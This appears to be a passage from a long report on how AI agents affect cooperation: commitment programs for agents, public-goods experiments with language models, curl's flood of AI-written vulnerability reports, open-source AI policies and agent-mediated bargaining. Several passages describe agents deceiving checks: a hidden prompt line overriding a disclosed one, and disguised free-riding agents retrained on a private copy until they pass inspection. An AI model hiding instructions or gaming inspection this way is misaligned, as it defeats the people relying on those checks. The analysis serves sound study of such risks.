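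Prompts are especially awkward to disclose because they often contain secrets, such as the highest price the owner would pay. The owner could reveal only part of the prompt, but the hidden part might contain an instruction to ignore the revealed part.

A safer design puts the promise into a short, ordinary program that stands between the model and the owner's bank account. The model can propose any payment, but the program blocks those that would break the agreement. Both sides can read the program and use attestation to confirm that it is running. They could also run it on a computer that both trust, which is close to what Tennenholtz had in mind. This works for a promise to pay when a shipment arrives, as long as the program can confirm the arrival, but it would not work for a promise to review code carefully, because no short program can check whether a review was careful.

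The developer of a closed model could provide much of this without publishing anything. It knows which model and prompt each customer is using, so it could vouch for both, and the customer could not alter the weights. Open weights help more when the two sides cannot agree on a company to trust, as might happen between firms in rival countries, though both sides would still have to agree on a chip manufacturer to trust.

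### When people choose how agents behave

Inspection helps people who want to prove that their agents are cooperative, but many owners may prefer selfish ones. Hintze and Adami (2024) compared three ways of controlling agents in a computer simulation with no human participants. Their paper, *Promoting Cooperation in the Public Goods Game using Artificial Intelligent Agents*, later appeared in *npj Complexity*.

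In the simulation, 1,024 players repeatedly joined groups of five. Each could put one unit into a common pot or keep it. The computer multiplied the pot by a number r and divided it equally among the five, so a player who contributed got back r/5 of that unit. Contributing therefore increased a player's own earnings only if r was above 5. Players who earned more left more copies of themselves in the next generation. The simulation then replaced some of each player's partners with AI agents.

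In one version, the agents always contributed. This enlarged the pot, but r still had to exceed 5 before players contributed, because players who kept their unit gained just as much from the agents' contributions as those who gave it. In another version, each player decided how often the surrounding agents would contribute. Players evolved to make the agents contribute while keeping their own money. The threshold did not change, so control over the agents made the players themselves neither more nor less cooperative.

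Only agents that copied the player lowered the threshold. If two of a player's four partners are copying agents, the player's contribution leads to two more. The three contributions together return 3r/5 to the player, so the player gains by contributing once r exceeds 5/3. If a fraction ρ of the partners copy the player, the threshold is 5 / (1 + 4ρ), which falls to 1 when every partner copies.

The version with player control does not closely resemble people modifying their own agents, because players set the behaviour of agents around them and paid none of those agents' costs. Someone who runs an agent normally pays for whatever it gives away, and so has a reason to make it selfish. Copying agents worked because nobody could change them, but an owner who had to pay for such an agent's contributions would also gain by retraining it to keep the money. A rule requiring all agents to copy would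 be easier to enforce on a few closed services than on millions of downloaded models.

Copying also requires the agent to know what the person did. Adami points out in *Can an AI agent make you play nice?* (2024) that people do not carry signs identifying them as cooperators, so a real agent would have to judge from their behaviour whether they are, and would sometimes be wrong.

But in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026) describe models in which a small share of agents that always cooperate is enough to stabilise cooperation, although this depends on assumptions such as how strongly a strategy's success determines whether it spreads. They also cite experiments in which players who always cooperated helped to sustain cooperation among more selfish people.

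Delegating decisions to an agent can make people more cooperative. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports an experiment in which people had to contribute enough to avert a shared risk. Groups cooperated more and averted the risk more often when participants delegated their decisions to an agent. The benefit was smaller in groups that mixed people and agents.

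### Models that reason more and give less

An owner can make an agent less generous without touching its weights, simply by choosing a different model or telling it to think for longer. Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, gave models a single chance to contribute to a pot that would double and then be split among four players. No people took part. Each model played 100 times, with these rates of contribution:

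| Developer | Ordinary model | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o: 96% | o1: 20% |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash: 100% | Flash Thinking: 2% |
| DeepSeek | V3: 23% | R1: 0% |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet: 99% | With extended thinking: 93% |

In a single round, keeping a unit is the most profitable choice, because a player who contributes it gets back only half. The drop therefore doesn't show that the reasoning models made mistakes. But Li and Shirado also had OpenAI's models play ten rounds in groups of four, and told them that future interactions were uncertain. Groups of only GPT-4o earned an average of 3,932 points, compared with 740 for groups of only o1. When two of each played together, cooperation fell below 50% because GPT-4o contributed less over time. The o1 models started to contribute more, but not enough to offset this.

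Within mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o. Choosing a model is therefore itself a collective action problem, since each owner gains by picking the more calculating one, but everyone ends up poorer if all do so. This problem arises even without open release, as three of the four developers in the table offered their models only as closed services. Open weights also let an owner train away any generosity the developer built in, without anyone noticing.

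These models are nearly two years old, but the newer ones in Kundu and colleagues' experiment also free-rode in a single round. But their behaviour depends heavily on the rules. In Tewolde's experiment, described earlier, models that almost never cooperated without supporting rules cooperated most of the time once they could sign contracts.

### How people react to each other's AI

Most results so far come from simulations and from models playing each other, but an experiment with people suggests that AI can harm cooperation even among those who don't use it. In *Cooperation and Coordination When Others May Use AI*, Atella-Suri and Kube (2026) gave each participant 20 tokens, worth €2, to keep or put into a common pot. Each token in the pot paid 0.4 tokens to each of the group's four members. None of the people in the main comparison could use AI. Some knew that nobody else in their group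 could either, while others knew that some members might.

People put in an average of 9.53 tokens when nobody could use AI and 7.39 when others might, a fall of 22%. (The paper gives 29%, which is the difference as a share of the lower figure.) In another game, where everyone's earnings from a joint project depended on the member who worked least hard, effort fell by 18%. Atella-Suri and Kube had expected AI to help in that game, because it might show people that they would all gain by working hard.

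About as many participants as before were willing to contribute if others did, so they did not seem to have become more selfish. But they felt more distant from people who might use AI, and in the common-pot game they thought others would consider a smaller contribution appropriate. Such beliefs can spread, since people who expect less from others give less themselves. The stakes were small, and because each game lasted only one round, people had no chance to discover that their fears were exaggerated.

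The experiment didn't distinguish between open and closed AI, and a free chatbot would give people the same reason for suspicion. Proof of how other members' agents were set up might reassure people, but the experiment didn't test this.

People also react to how an agent behaves. *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* describes an experiment in which 1,152 participants could exchange messages with selfish, cooperative or fair agents before playing a game with them. Only the fair agents got as much cooperation from participants as human partners did. They sometimes broke their promises, as human players do, but still established cooperation as the norm. So an owner who makes an agent as selfish as possible may lose some of the gain when people stop cooperating with it.

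Agents can also increase cooperation without playing the game themselves. In *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups*, Shirado and Christakis (2020) ran a public goods game with 1,024 people in 64 networks and added bots that intervened in people's choice of partners. Cooperation rose from 60.4% to 79.4%, a higher rate than with bots that joined the game and copied what others did. The bots that intervened in partner choice followed simple programmed rules, so a community could run something similar without a powerful model. The community would need to control its own platform, because a member who could reprogram the bots might use them to attract generous partners.

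### How good does inspection have to be?

Inspection can support cooperation even if it misses some selfish agents. Suppose two companies with no past or future dealings each delegate a decision to an agent that cooperates only if the other agent passes a check, and that honest agents always pass. If both companies use honest agents, each gets 3. A company that instead disguises a free-riding agent gets 5 if the agent passes and 1 if it fails. If disguised agents pass with probability m, cheating earns 1 + 4m on average, which is less than 3 as long as m is below one half. The companies could therefore cooperate even if the check missed 40% of disguised agents.

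Open release can raise or lower m. Both companies can test the published model as thoroughly as they like, which makes hidden faults easier to find. But a cheat can practise on a private copy and keep retraining it until it passes every test he knows. The honest side does better when the tests are unpredictable, when hardware can confirm which copy is running, or when a short program can enforce the promise. If nobody checks, m is 1 and cheating yields 5. Cooperation then depends on repeated dealings, reputation and rules, just as it would if the weights had stayed private.

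## What has cheap AI done to volunteer communities?

Volunteer communities have long depended on repeated dealings, reputation and rules. The time it took to contribute also happened to protect them from low-quality work, because most people did so only when they had something worth sending. AI has removed much of this protection. The effects are easiest to see in open-source software, where volunteers do most of their work in public.

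### Effort as a filter

Suppose somebody is deciding whether to report a possible fault to a software project. Writing the report takes c minutes. If the project accepts it, the sender gains money or prestige worth V minutes of their time. If p is the chance of acceptance, a self-interested person sends the report when

pV > c, which means p > c / V.

Suppose an accepted report is worth 120 minutes of the sender's time (V = 120) and takes 60 minutes to prepare (c = 60). Sending it is then worthwhile only if the chance of acceptance is above 50%. If AI cuts the preparation time to 2 minutes, a chance of just under 2% is enough. The maintainer still needs, say, 30 minutes to check each report, so the time she spends per sound report rises from one hour when half the reports are sound to 30 hours when one in sixty is. The same calculation applies to public offices that invite comments from citizens.

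Most people would not send a report that was almost certainly wrong, because they don't want to waste a stranger's time. But a few people who don't mind can still send volunteers a lot of bad reports, because AI lets each of them write thirty in the hour that one used to take.

A project can try to restore the filter by offering a smaller reward, adding a task that AI does not shorten, or penalising rejected senders. If a rejected sender loses B minutes, perhaps because of a ban, sending is worthwhile only when the chance of acceptance is at least (c + B) / (V + B).

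| Situation | Cost of sending | Value if accepted | Cost of rejection | Lowest chance worth taking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 60 | 120 | 0 | 50% |
| With AI | 2 | 120 | 0 | 1.7% |
| With AI and a smaller reward | 2 | 30 | 0 | 6.7% |
| With AI and a ban | 2 | 120 | 30 | 21% |
| With AI and an extra half-hour task | 32 | 120 | 0 | 27% |

A ban would bring the threshold back to 50% only if it made the sender lose 116 minutes, but someone who can open a new account in five minutes loses only about five.

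The old filter also kept out useful work. People who thought they had a 40% chance of being right stayed silent, as did people who had noticed a real fault but lacked the skill to demonstrate it. Cheap AI lets both groups contribute. If AI makes most reports correct, it no longer matters how confident people are before they submit one, but the maintainer still has to read them all.

### Poor reports at curl

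The best-documented case is curl, a free program and code library for moving data across the internet. Daniel Stenberg founded it thirty years ago and still leads it. In *The pressure* (2026), he estimates that it has about thirty billion installations, in phones, cars, televisions and much else. In September 2025, a team of seven experienced maintainers assessed the three or four security reports the project received each week. Each assessment took between a few hours and several days and usually involved several people, according to Stenberg's *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025).

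From April 2019, curl offered rewards for reports of real vulnerabilities, which are faults that an attacker could exploit. The scheme uncovered 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and paid out more than $100,000. In most years more than 15% of reports identified real vulnerabilities, but in 2025 the share fell below 5%.

Stenberg explained the decline in a talk that Brockmeier (2026) describes in *Open source security in spite of AI*. Finding something to report used to take a lot of work, which limited how many reports the team received. Now anyone could ask ChatGPT to find a security problem, tell it to make the problem sound horrible, and send the result. Because a critical flaw could earn up to $10,000, senders labelled everything critical. One report from May 2025 described an attack on curl's handling of HTTP/3, a recent version of the main web protocol. It included detailed output from a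 debugging tool, but the output was fake and the supposedly flawed function did not exist.

Stenberg tried several ways to discourage bad reports. He used a form to ask senders whether they had used AI, but people stopped admitting it after three or four reports. He banned people, but they could come back the next day with new accounts. Public shaming helped a little. He also considered an entry fee, but thought international payments would be too much work and a fee would put off people with real findings. At the end of January 2026, curl stopped paying rewards.

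Stenberg suspected that the money explained much of the flood, but it can't have been the only cause. Figures from HackerOne, which hosted the scheme, showed that reports to other projects that paid rewards, such as Ruby, Node and Rails, had stayed flat or fallen slightly. An audience member at Stenberg's talk said that security reports to their project had risen by 600%, although it had never paid for any.

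Skilled people got much better results from AI during the same months. Two researchers sent the team 809 possible faults that the AI tools ZeroPath and Aisle had found. About 15% were real and the team fixed them, according to Stenberg's newsletter *Daniel's week* for 17 October 2025.

### Better reports, and more of them

Reports fell sharply after the rewards ended, but they returned in March 2026 and were now good. Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (April 2026) that poor AI reports were no longer a problem. Once again, 15 or 16% of reports described real vulnerabilities, and many of the others described ordinary bugs. But reports were arriving about twice as fast as in 2025. Maintainers of the Linux kernel, Firefox, Python and more than twenty other projects told him they saw the same trend. Because the rewards ended just as models were improving, nobody can say how much each change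 improved the reports.

By May, curl was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate. Stenberg was spending almost all his working time on them. He was already working fifty hours a week or more, and his wife told him for the first time that she was worried about how much he worked. He asked companies that depend on curl to pay for support contracts so the project could hire more people, but he did not expect much to change.

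In July, curl's maintainers stopped accepting vulnerability reports for a month. Stenberg (2026), in *What the bliss taught us*, called this possibly their best decision in a long time. They caught up with other work and remembered why they enjoyed it. Paying customers still received support during the break, which gave worried companies a good reason to sign up, but none did. Stenberg concluded that commercial users were not worried. They may also have been free-riding, as Olson would have expected of such a large group. Apple has included curl in its operating systems since 2001 and, according to Stenberg, has never sponsored the project or bought support from it.

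The flood continued in the autumn. In May the team had estimated that curl might publish 55 vulnerabilities in 2026. By mid-September it had already published 45, according to *Daniel's week* for 18 September 2026, and another 24 followed with the October release. One of these, found by Anthropic, was the first the project had rated high severity since 2023. In rare circumstances, an attacker could have used it to run their own code on someone else's machine.

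Stenberg wrote in *Daniel's week* for 24 October 2026 that about ten reports a day had come in for several days that month. If each took four hours to assess, that would be a full day's work for five people. Better reports can take longer, because the team can't dismiss them at a glance. Stenberg's slides *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026) describe AI vulnerability reports as easy to generate, hard to process and rarely accompanied by a fix.

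Some people advised Stenberg to ignore anything made with AI. In *ignore the slop* (2026), he replied that the security reports were usually accurate, and that all of the hundreds received in recent months had involved AI. Ignoring them would leave real vulnerabilities for attackers to find.

Instead, since 26 October, curl has handled all but the most serious vulnerabilities in public, so that anybody can help to assess and repair them. Projects normally keep a vulnerability secret until they have repaired it. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, accepts that working in public gives attackers slightly more time to exploit each flaw, but he thought the team could not carry on otherwise.

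The change seems to have brought in helpers. By 21 November, curl had merged code from more than 200 people in 2026, a record. Only fourteen people had each made at least ten accepted changes that year, and five of them were newcomers. Two weeks later, Stenberg wrote that many of the new contributors were clearly using AI to get the help and confidence they needed. The public list of small faults also gave them somewhere to start. Stenberg now spends more time reviewing other people's work, and thinks this is good for the project.

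Cheap AI at first took up a great deal of the curl project's time with almost no benefit. It later took up even more, though the results were valuable. Users have a safer program, and the project has more contributors than ever. But a few experienced people still have to approve every change, and they have less time to develop anything new.

### How projects have responded

Many other projects have written rules about AI. *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli, 2026) analyses 281 policies found among the 2,000 most popular projects on GitHub, the main website for sharing and developing code, and 36 other well-known projects and organisations. Of these policies, 83.3% allow or encourage people to contribute code made with AI, and 14.9% forbid it. About two-thirds require a person to be closely involved, for example by testing the code and being able to explain it.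 Nearly half require contributors to disclose that they used AI.

Disclosure is difficult to enforce, as the curl project found. If reviewers treat AI work with more suspicion, people who admit to using AI are worse off than those who hide it. Some projects want people to write their own messages even if AI wrote their code. Of the 281 policies, 27.8% ban AI from conversations with maintainers, twice as many as allow it. Such a ban makes sense if maintainers use conversation to find out whether contributors understand their own work, but it is no easier to enforce than disclosure.

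Projects also punish poor contributions. The most common measure Hora and colleagues found was closing pull requests (proposed code changes) with little or no review. This saves reviewers time and effort, but they will also reject some good work. The next most common was banning the sender. The developers of Ghostty, a program for typing commands, keep a public list of people who send poor AI work, which other projects can also use. A shared list makes a bad reputation harder to escape, although people can still change names, and a mistaken accusation could damage someone's reputation across projects.

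Other projects limit how much each person can send. Kilo Code asks contributors to have no more than three pull requests open at a time, and curl has lowered its limit to two. These limits help when one person sends too many pull requests, but not when a thousand people send one each.

A stricter approach is for a project to accept work only from people its members already know. GitHub lets projects restrict pull requests this way, and PocketBase accepts them only from existing collaborators. A project can also let in a newcomer if a member vouches for them. The ease of creating new accounts is then no longer a problem, because an account can't be used to contribute until a member vouches for its owner. Members who vouch carelessly can lose their own standing. But honest newcomers who know nobody have to find a sponsor before anyone has seen their work.

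Newcomers may already be worse off because of other people's poor work. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam et al., 2026) describes a study of 294 projects in which the share of one-time contributors' changes that were successful fell about 18% below its estimated level without AI. It also cites older research in which casual contributors were 49% of contributors to popular projects but made only 1.7% of the changes. A project that shuts them out therefore loses little code at first, but later it has fewer regular contributors, because they all start as newcomers.

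Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 people who review code and found that most would not reject a change just because AI had made it. They wanted a limited change with a clear reason and evidence that it worked, from someone who would answer questions and maintain the code afterwards. With newcomers, they cared more about how the person took part in the current discussion than about their profile. A project could require this of every contributor and still be open to anyone, but somebody must read enough of each submission to see whether it meets the standard.

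STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, is trying something similar for 2027. Its programme committee explained in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI had made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Authors may use AI, but each may submit at most five papers. Submissions are public and carry the authors' names, and each needs a video of an author explaining the work. Making a video takes time even if AI wrote the paper, and explaining something badly in public is embarrassing, so the new filter tests understanding more directly than the old one did.

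Submissions have risen despite the rules. The two previous conferences drew about 800, and in November 2026 the public list for 2027 showed 1,665. Without the rules there might have been even more, and the papers might have been worse, but reviewers still have far more to read.

### When the work is easy to check

Some volunteer communities can use AI without overloading their reviewers. For example, some hobbyists reconstruct the source code of old video games from the finished programs, which used to take teams of volunteers years. AI is well suited to this because a computer can check the result against the original game, so nobody has to read thousands of doubtful submissions.

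AI has damaged the community of hobbyists who reverse-engineer video games. On 15 October 2026 the hobbyist site decomp.dev announced that it was closing and said that AI had broken the community side of the work, as 404 Media reported in *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (2026). AI has made it much easier to reconstruct a game, but a person who uses it has less need of a team, and the team may have been the reason many members took part. Better filters for contributions would not help, because bad contributions were not the problem.

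This is only one community, and the site's explanation is its organisers' own view. The members may also find something else to do together. But it is a reason not to judge a community only by what it produces, since AI was a success by that measure.

### Will maintainers still have a reason to share?

*Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (Koren, Békés and colleagues, 2026) makes a more general argument about people needing each other less. "Vibe coding" means telling an AI agent what a program should do and letting it write the code. The agent often chooses open-source packages to build on, and its user may never learn which ones. A user who doesn't know which packages were used does not read their websites, report faults in them or hire their authors.

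The paper presents this as an economic model. A developer puts work into a package before knowing how good it will be, then decides whether to release it. Releasing it takes more work, because the developer has to document and maintain it, so they do so only if the reward from its users justifies that extra work. The reward may be reputation, job offers or paid work, but in the main version of the model it comes only from people who use the package directly. If a fraction v of users use it through an AI agent instead, the average reward per user falls to (1 − v) times its old level.

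AI also encourages developers by making packages easier to use and new software cheaper to build. Whether more or fewer people start new projects depends on whether this outweighs the loss of reward when packages are used through agents. If 70% of use goes through agents, then under the paper's preferred values the cost of developing a package falls by about 12% and the reward per user falls by 70%. A fall in reward of more than about 11% would be enough to reduce the number of people starting new projects.

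The model then implies that developers start about 74% fewer projects and release 70% fewer packages. The average quality of released packages also falls by about 5%, because with fewer projects competing for users, slightly weaker ones become worth releasing. Users are about 36% worse off, even after counting the convenience of AI, because they have far fewer packages to choose from.

Koren and colleagues give the example of Tailwind CSS, a toolkit for designing web pages. Its use has kept growing, but its creator reported that visits to the documentation had fallen by about 40% since early 2023 and Tailwind's revenue by close to 80%. They also cite research finding that ChatGPT reduced activity on Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions, by about a quarter within six months.

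The bleak result depends heavily on where developers' rewards come from. In the model, developers would start as many projects as before if at least 84% of a project's income did not depend on how people used it. Support contracts and grants can provide such income. curl earns money from support, and it has had a record number of contributors while Tailwind has lost most of its revenue. Some people also maintain software mainly because they enjoy it. They might even welcome fewer visitors, but they don't welcome large numbers of reports, and the model leaves out the effort of reviewing other people's work.

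The model also treats each package as the work of one developer, so it can't show whether AI helps people join an existing project. Some of its numbers come from elsewhere. For example, the figure for how easily users switch between packages comes from a study of video games.

Koren and colleagues suggest that AI companies should pay maintainers in proportion to how often agents use their packages, much as Spotify pays musicians. AI services already measure what their customers do in detail, so they could calculate the payments. But this creates another collective action problem among the companies, and open weights would make it harder to solve. Nobody automatically counts what an agent does on a private computer, and the computer's owner pays no subscription that could be shared with maintainers. A tax or a general fund could cover such users, although the payments would be less closely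 tied to use.

### Do projects gain contributors?

The findings in *From Conversation to Contribution* (July 2026) seem more hopeful. Fang, Zhang and colleagues collected conversations that programmers had with AI assistants and saved in public projects. For 608 projects, they could compare activity before and after the first such conversation. The average number of active contributors rose from 1.4 to 1.7, and the most active person made a smaller share of the changes.

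But the typical project still had a single contributor, and a few people continued to handle discussion and review. The average number of changes per month fell from 19.2 to 7.7, and projects took longer to deal with reported problems. The gain in contributors did not appear in 114 larger, older projects, which averaged five contributors each. In those projects, the share of contributors who were active fell from 88% to 74%.

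Fang and colleagues acknowledge that their study does not show that AI caused any of these changes. It has no comparison group of similar projects that did not adopt AI. Most of the projects were very young, and a project that one person has just started may gain a second contributor and then slow down, with or without AI. Projects may also adopt AI when they are changing in other ways. And programmers who save their AI conversations in public may be unusually willing to share their work.

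Fang and colleagues also summarise earlier studies designed to measure cause and effect. One found that adopting Cursor, an AI programming tool, sped up development temporarily but made code more complex for longer. Another found that GitHub's Copilot increased output and participation in open-source projects, but that changes took longer to integrate. This fits what happened at curl, where AI brought in more helpers and gave the reviewers more to do.

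These findings don't directly contradict Koren and colleagues. Fang and colleagues studied programmers who used AI on their own projects, whereas the harm in Koren and colleagues' economic model comes from users who never contact the project. So a project could gain a few contributors from AI and still lose its income.

Fang and colleagues surveyed programmers, and 76% said AI made it easier to contribute to open source. They worried more about other people's AI code than about their own, and expected it to need more maintenance. Only 25 people answered, but the difference suggests that goodwill may suffer because people know how much care they took over their own AI-assisted work, while a reviewer sees only the finished code.

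### What closed models did

All the main problems, from invented reports to lost visitors, would probably have appeared even if every model had stayed closed. Stenberg blamed people who asked ChatGPT to find vulnerabilities. The programmers in the study by Fang and colleagues used commercial tools such as Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code, and Koren and colleagues based their argument on similar products. People who report faults to curl rarely say which model they used, so nobody knows what share of the reports came from open-weight models.

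A closed developer can also flood a project with reports by itself. In November 2026 Anthropic's free scanning service sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, reports that the team confirmed five as vulnerabilities. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, three were not faults at all, and one recommended a change that would have created the vulnerability it warned about. Nearly all the reports were useful, but most exaggerated the danger, and many described situations users were unlikely to encounter. Another 25 findings arrived a month later.

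However, curl had asked for these reports, and Stenberg said he might reconsider if they stayed so trivial. A single company scanning a project can avoid reporting the same fault twice, whereas strangers running similar tools often send duplicates. Developers of closed models can limit customers who send hundreds of reports, but they did not prevent the flood of 2025.

### Are open models built cooperatively?

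Open AI models have so far drawn in far fewer volunteers than open-source software has. *From OSS to Open Source AI* (Ye and Zhou, 2026) compared about 1.4 million software projects on GitHub with a similar number of AI models on Hugging Face. By the paper's measures, people interacted over a hundred times more on the software projects. Of the people who contributed directly to the models, 98.91% either belonged to the organisation that had published the model or worked for Hugging Face.

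The conversations also differed, with users of open-source software often reporting faults and suggesting improvements to the shared program, while users of open models more often asked how to run the models or discussed how well they performed. Users who wanted a better model usually adapted their own copy. Most of the many models that people have built on Qwen are separate adaptations of this kind, and their improvements do not get added to Qwen itself.

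Ye and Zhou's interviews suggest several reasons, including the cost of training, the lack of suitable tools and companies' commercial plans. Models are also harder to work on together than ordinary software. A reviewer can read a volunteer's one-line fix to curl before accepting it, but retraining a model changes a huge number of weights at once, and no reviewer can read them to see what else has changed. Two volunteers who have each improved a copy of a model also can't simply combine their work, as two programmers usually can.

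The comparison probably overstates the difference somewhat. Teams often build a model elsewhere and upload only the finished files to Hugging Face, so some of their cooperation isn't visible there. Researchers around the world also built the language model BLOOM together, but they worked in a project called BigScience that was organised from the beginning, rather than as strangers improving a file that a company had released. For most open-weight models, anyone may take a copy, but the company that trained the model still decides what goes into the next version.

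## How does widely available AI change cooperation in and between organisations?

Companies and public bodies can prevent free-riding in ways that volunteer projects cannot. A company can refuse to pay a supplier for bad work, and a manager can order two departments to share what they know. AI changes the cost of contracts and management, so it may change which work people do as colleagues and which they do as customers and suppliers.

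### Why AI could make firms larger or smaller

In 1937 the economist Ronald Coase asked why firms exist when a business could hire a separate contractor for every task. He answered that using the market is expensive, because someone has to find a contractor, agree on a price, write a contract and check the work. Economists call these expenses transaction costs. Managing employees also costs money, so in Coase's theory a firm does a task in-house when managing it there costs less than buying it from someone else.

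AI agents could cheaply do much of the searching, negotiating and checking involved in trade. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, in *The Coasean Singularity?* (2025), expect this to change what firms make themselves and what they buy. Firms will not necessarily shrink, because AI can also help them manage their own staff by drawing up schedules, tracking progress and writing instructions.

For example, a furniture maker might need three tasks done each month. In the table, the first figure in each cell is the cost of arranging a contract and the second is the cost of managing the task in-house. The work itself costs the same either way.

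| Task | Before AI | AI halves contract costs and cuts management costs by a quarter | AI cuts contract costs by a quarter and halves management costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping | $100, $140: buy | $50, $105: buy | $75, $70: in-house |
| Packaging design | $200, $180: in-house | $100, $135: buy | $150, $90: in-house |
| Machine repair | $360, $200: in-house | $180, $150: in-house | $270, $100: in-house |

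The firm starts with two of the three tasks in-house. It keeps only one if AI mainly makes contracts cheaper, and takes on all three if AI mainly makes management cheaper. If AI cut both costs by the same percentage, the firm would keep the same two tasks in-house, however large the cut. A task belongs in-house when mM < cC, where C and M are the old contract and management costs and c and m are the fractions of them that remain. AI therefore affects which tasks belong in-house only through the ratio of c to m.

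Open weights could favour cooperation within firms or between them. A firm that trains a private model on its own records may find its staff easier to manage, while two firms may find it easier to sign a contract if both can inspect the AI that would arbitrate their disputes. A firm can also take on more tasks while employing fewer people, if AI does some of the work.

### Cheaper markets can become crowded

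Shahidi and colleagues expect people to use AI agents first where they already pay human agents, as in house sales and recruitment. An AI agent can compare thousands of offers and keep negotiating for months because its time costs so little. It could also spot when someone's phone contract doesn't suit how much they use their phone. Companies that profit from customers' poor choices would then have to compete on price and quality.

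Agents could also make it practical to use better methods of matching people. In one method from 1962, every job seeker applies to her favourite employer. Each employer provisionally keeps the best applicants it has room for and rejects the rest, who apply to their next choice, and so on until no rejected applicant has anywhere left to apply. At the end, no worker and employer would both prefer each other to their own matches, and no job seeker can gain by lying about her preferences. Few labour markets use this method, partly because it requires people to rank a huge number of options. An agent could produce the ranking from a conversation about what its owner wants.

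Another of their examples is a job applicant who wants to know about maternity leave but worries about what the employer will infer if she asks. If all applicants' agents commit in advance to ask every legally permitted question, and pass on only the answers their owners need, the question no longer reveals anything about her.

But agents that are cheap to run also cause congestion. If an agent can write a tailored letter for every vacancy, each applicant gains by applying everywhere, and employers then struggle to find the right person. The maintainers of curl had the same problem with security reports, and the remedies are similar. Shahidi and colleagues expect websites to charge for posts or require proof of identity. The internet company Cloudflare already lets website owners charge AI agents that collect their pages.

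Sellers may also respond to capable shopping agents by making prices harder to compare, for example by splitting them into dozens of fees and conditions. Online sellers of the same product have largely continued to charge different prices, although many economists expected the internet to force them to charge the same one. When products differ, easier searching can raise prices, because buyers who find exactly what they want are less willing to switch. An agent that reveals too much about its owner could also help a seller work out the most that owner would pay.

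### Could agents bargain over noise and pollution?

Coase later applied similar reasoning to people who harm their neighbours. Suppose a delivery truck's fumes do $4 of harm to the people on a street, and avoiding the street would cost the delivery company $6. If the residents have a right to clean air, the company can pay them $5 and drive through. If the company has a right to use the street, it drives through without paying, because the residents would not pay $6 to prevent $4 of harm. The truck takes the same route in both cases, and only the payment differs. Economists call this result the Coase theorem. It assumes that bargaining costs nothing, but in reality the company would spend far more than $6 finding the residents and agreeing terms with them.

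In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Krier proposes that personal AI agents could make such bargains almost free. Krier works on policy at Google DeepMind but wrote it in a personal capacity. In one of his examples, the agent of a parent whose child has asthma sets a high price for diesel trucks to enter the street. A truck's agent either pays it or chooses another route. If a neighbour in labour needs to reach hospital, everyone's agents immediately drop their prices. A general ban on trucks could not distinguish between these cases. The essay describes no trial, so the idea's plausibility depends on four premises.

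Agents cannot bargain until somebody has decided whether the residents have a right to clean air or the company has a right to drive. Krier accepts this, and also that the outcome can depend on who starts with the right. He would start from existing law and let democratic politics change it. The asthmatic child's family might refuse to let the truck through for less than $20, yet be able to afford only $3 to keep it away. The truck then avoids the street if the family has the right and uses it if the company does. Rights would also be worth more once people could easily sell them, so companies would have more reason to lobby for them.

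**Honest statements of preference.** A developer who wants to put up an ugly building needs the agreement of all five homeowners, whose lowest acceptable payments are $10,000, $12,000, $15,000, $18,000 and $20,000. To stop anyone from holding out for far more, Krier suggests that each owner privately enter their minimum into software, which turns these into a single offer with the same payment for everyone. He argues that exaggerating would then gain an owner nothing and might lose the deal.

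However, all five must agree, so the developer must pay each owner the highest figure entered. If everyone is honest, that is $20,000 each. If any one of them enters $25,000 and the developer still accepts, every owner gets $5,000 more. Exaggerating raises the price unless another owner has entered a higher figure. The developer could instead name a fixed payment that each owner accepts or refuses, and then nobody would gain by lying. But a developer who could afford $90,000 in total could offer at most $18,000 each. The fifth owner, whose minimum is $20,000, would refuse, even though the five minimums add up to only $75,000. As with the bicycle sale discussed earlier, a rule that makes people honest can also prevent worthwhile deals.

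Krier's other remedy is a regular tax on the price an owner claims. At 1% a year, an owner who demanded $10 million to accept a building would owe $100,000 annually. However, an owner who adds a dollar to her price pays tax on it whether or not she sells, and gains it only if she does. She is therefore tempted to overstate her price if the yearly chance of a sale is above the tax rate, and to understate it if the chance is below.

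Dishonesty is an even greater problem when many people have to pay. Krier imagines 10,000 residents' agents forming a coalition against a polluting factory in a nanosecond. Suppose the smoke does $50 of harm to each resident and a filter costs $200,000, or $20 per resident. If the residents have a right to clean air, they will all want to join the coalition and demand compensation. If the factory has a right to pollute, they must buy the filter themselves. An agent that serves only its owner will then report that its owner doesn't mind the smoke, since the others can easily cover the missing $20. This is Olson's free-rider problem, which faster communication does not solve.

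To enforce small deals, Krier suggests deposits and reputations, backed by courts. A deposit would work well for a deal about trucks on a street, because a camera can confirm that a truck entered, but it is harder to prove which of three factories caused a smell. Krier also concedes that nobody can force a government to keep its bargains, and that someone planning to release a deadly pathogen will not negotiate. He leaves such threats to the state.

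Rich people may have stronger AI agents than poor people, because they can pay for far more computing, and Shahidi and colleagues think the price of agents may rise with the amount of computing they use. In Anthropic's marketplace experiment, people with the weaker model got worse deals without noticing. Krier notes that a billionaire's phone is no better than anyone else's, and suggests vouchers for people who cannot afford a good agent. Even if everyone had identical agents, a rich household could still outbid a poor one, so Krier would settle some matters, such as the character of a neighbourhood, by giving everyone an equal vote. Somebody would have to decide which matters are settled by vote and which are for sale.

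Readers raised further objections in comments on the Cosmos Institute website, which published the essay. One argued that if bargaining were easier, people would attempt much more of it, and suppliers would often decide that responding wasn't worthwhile. That reader suggested large go-between institutions as one solution, and thought that society needs institutions of every size. Another pointed out that much of this pricing is already possible and that people hate it.

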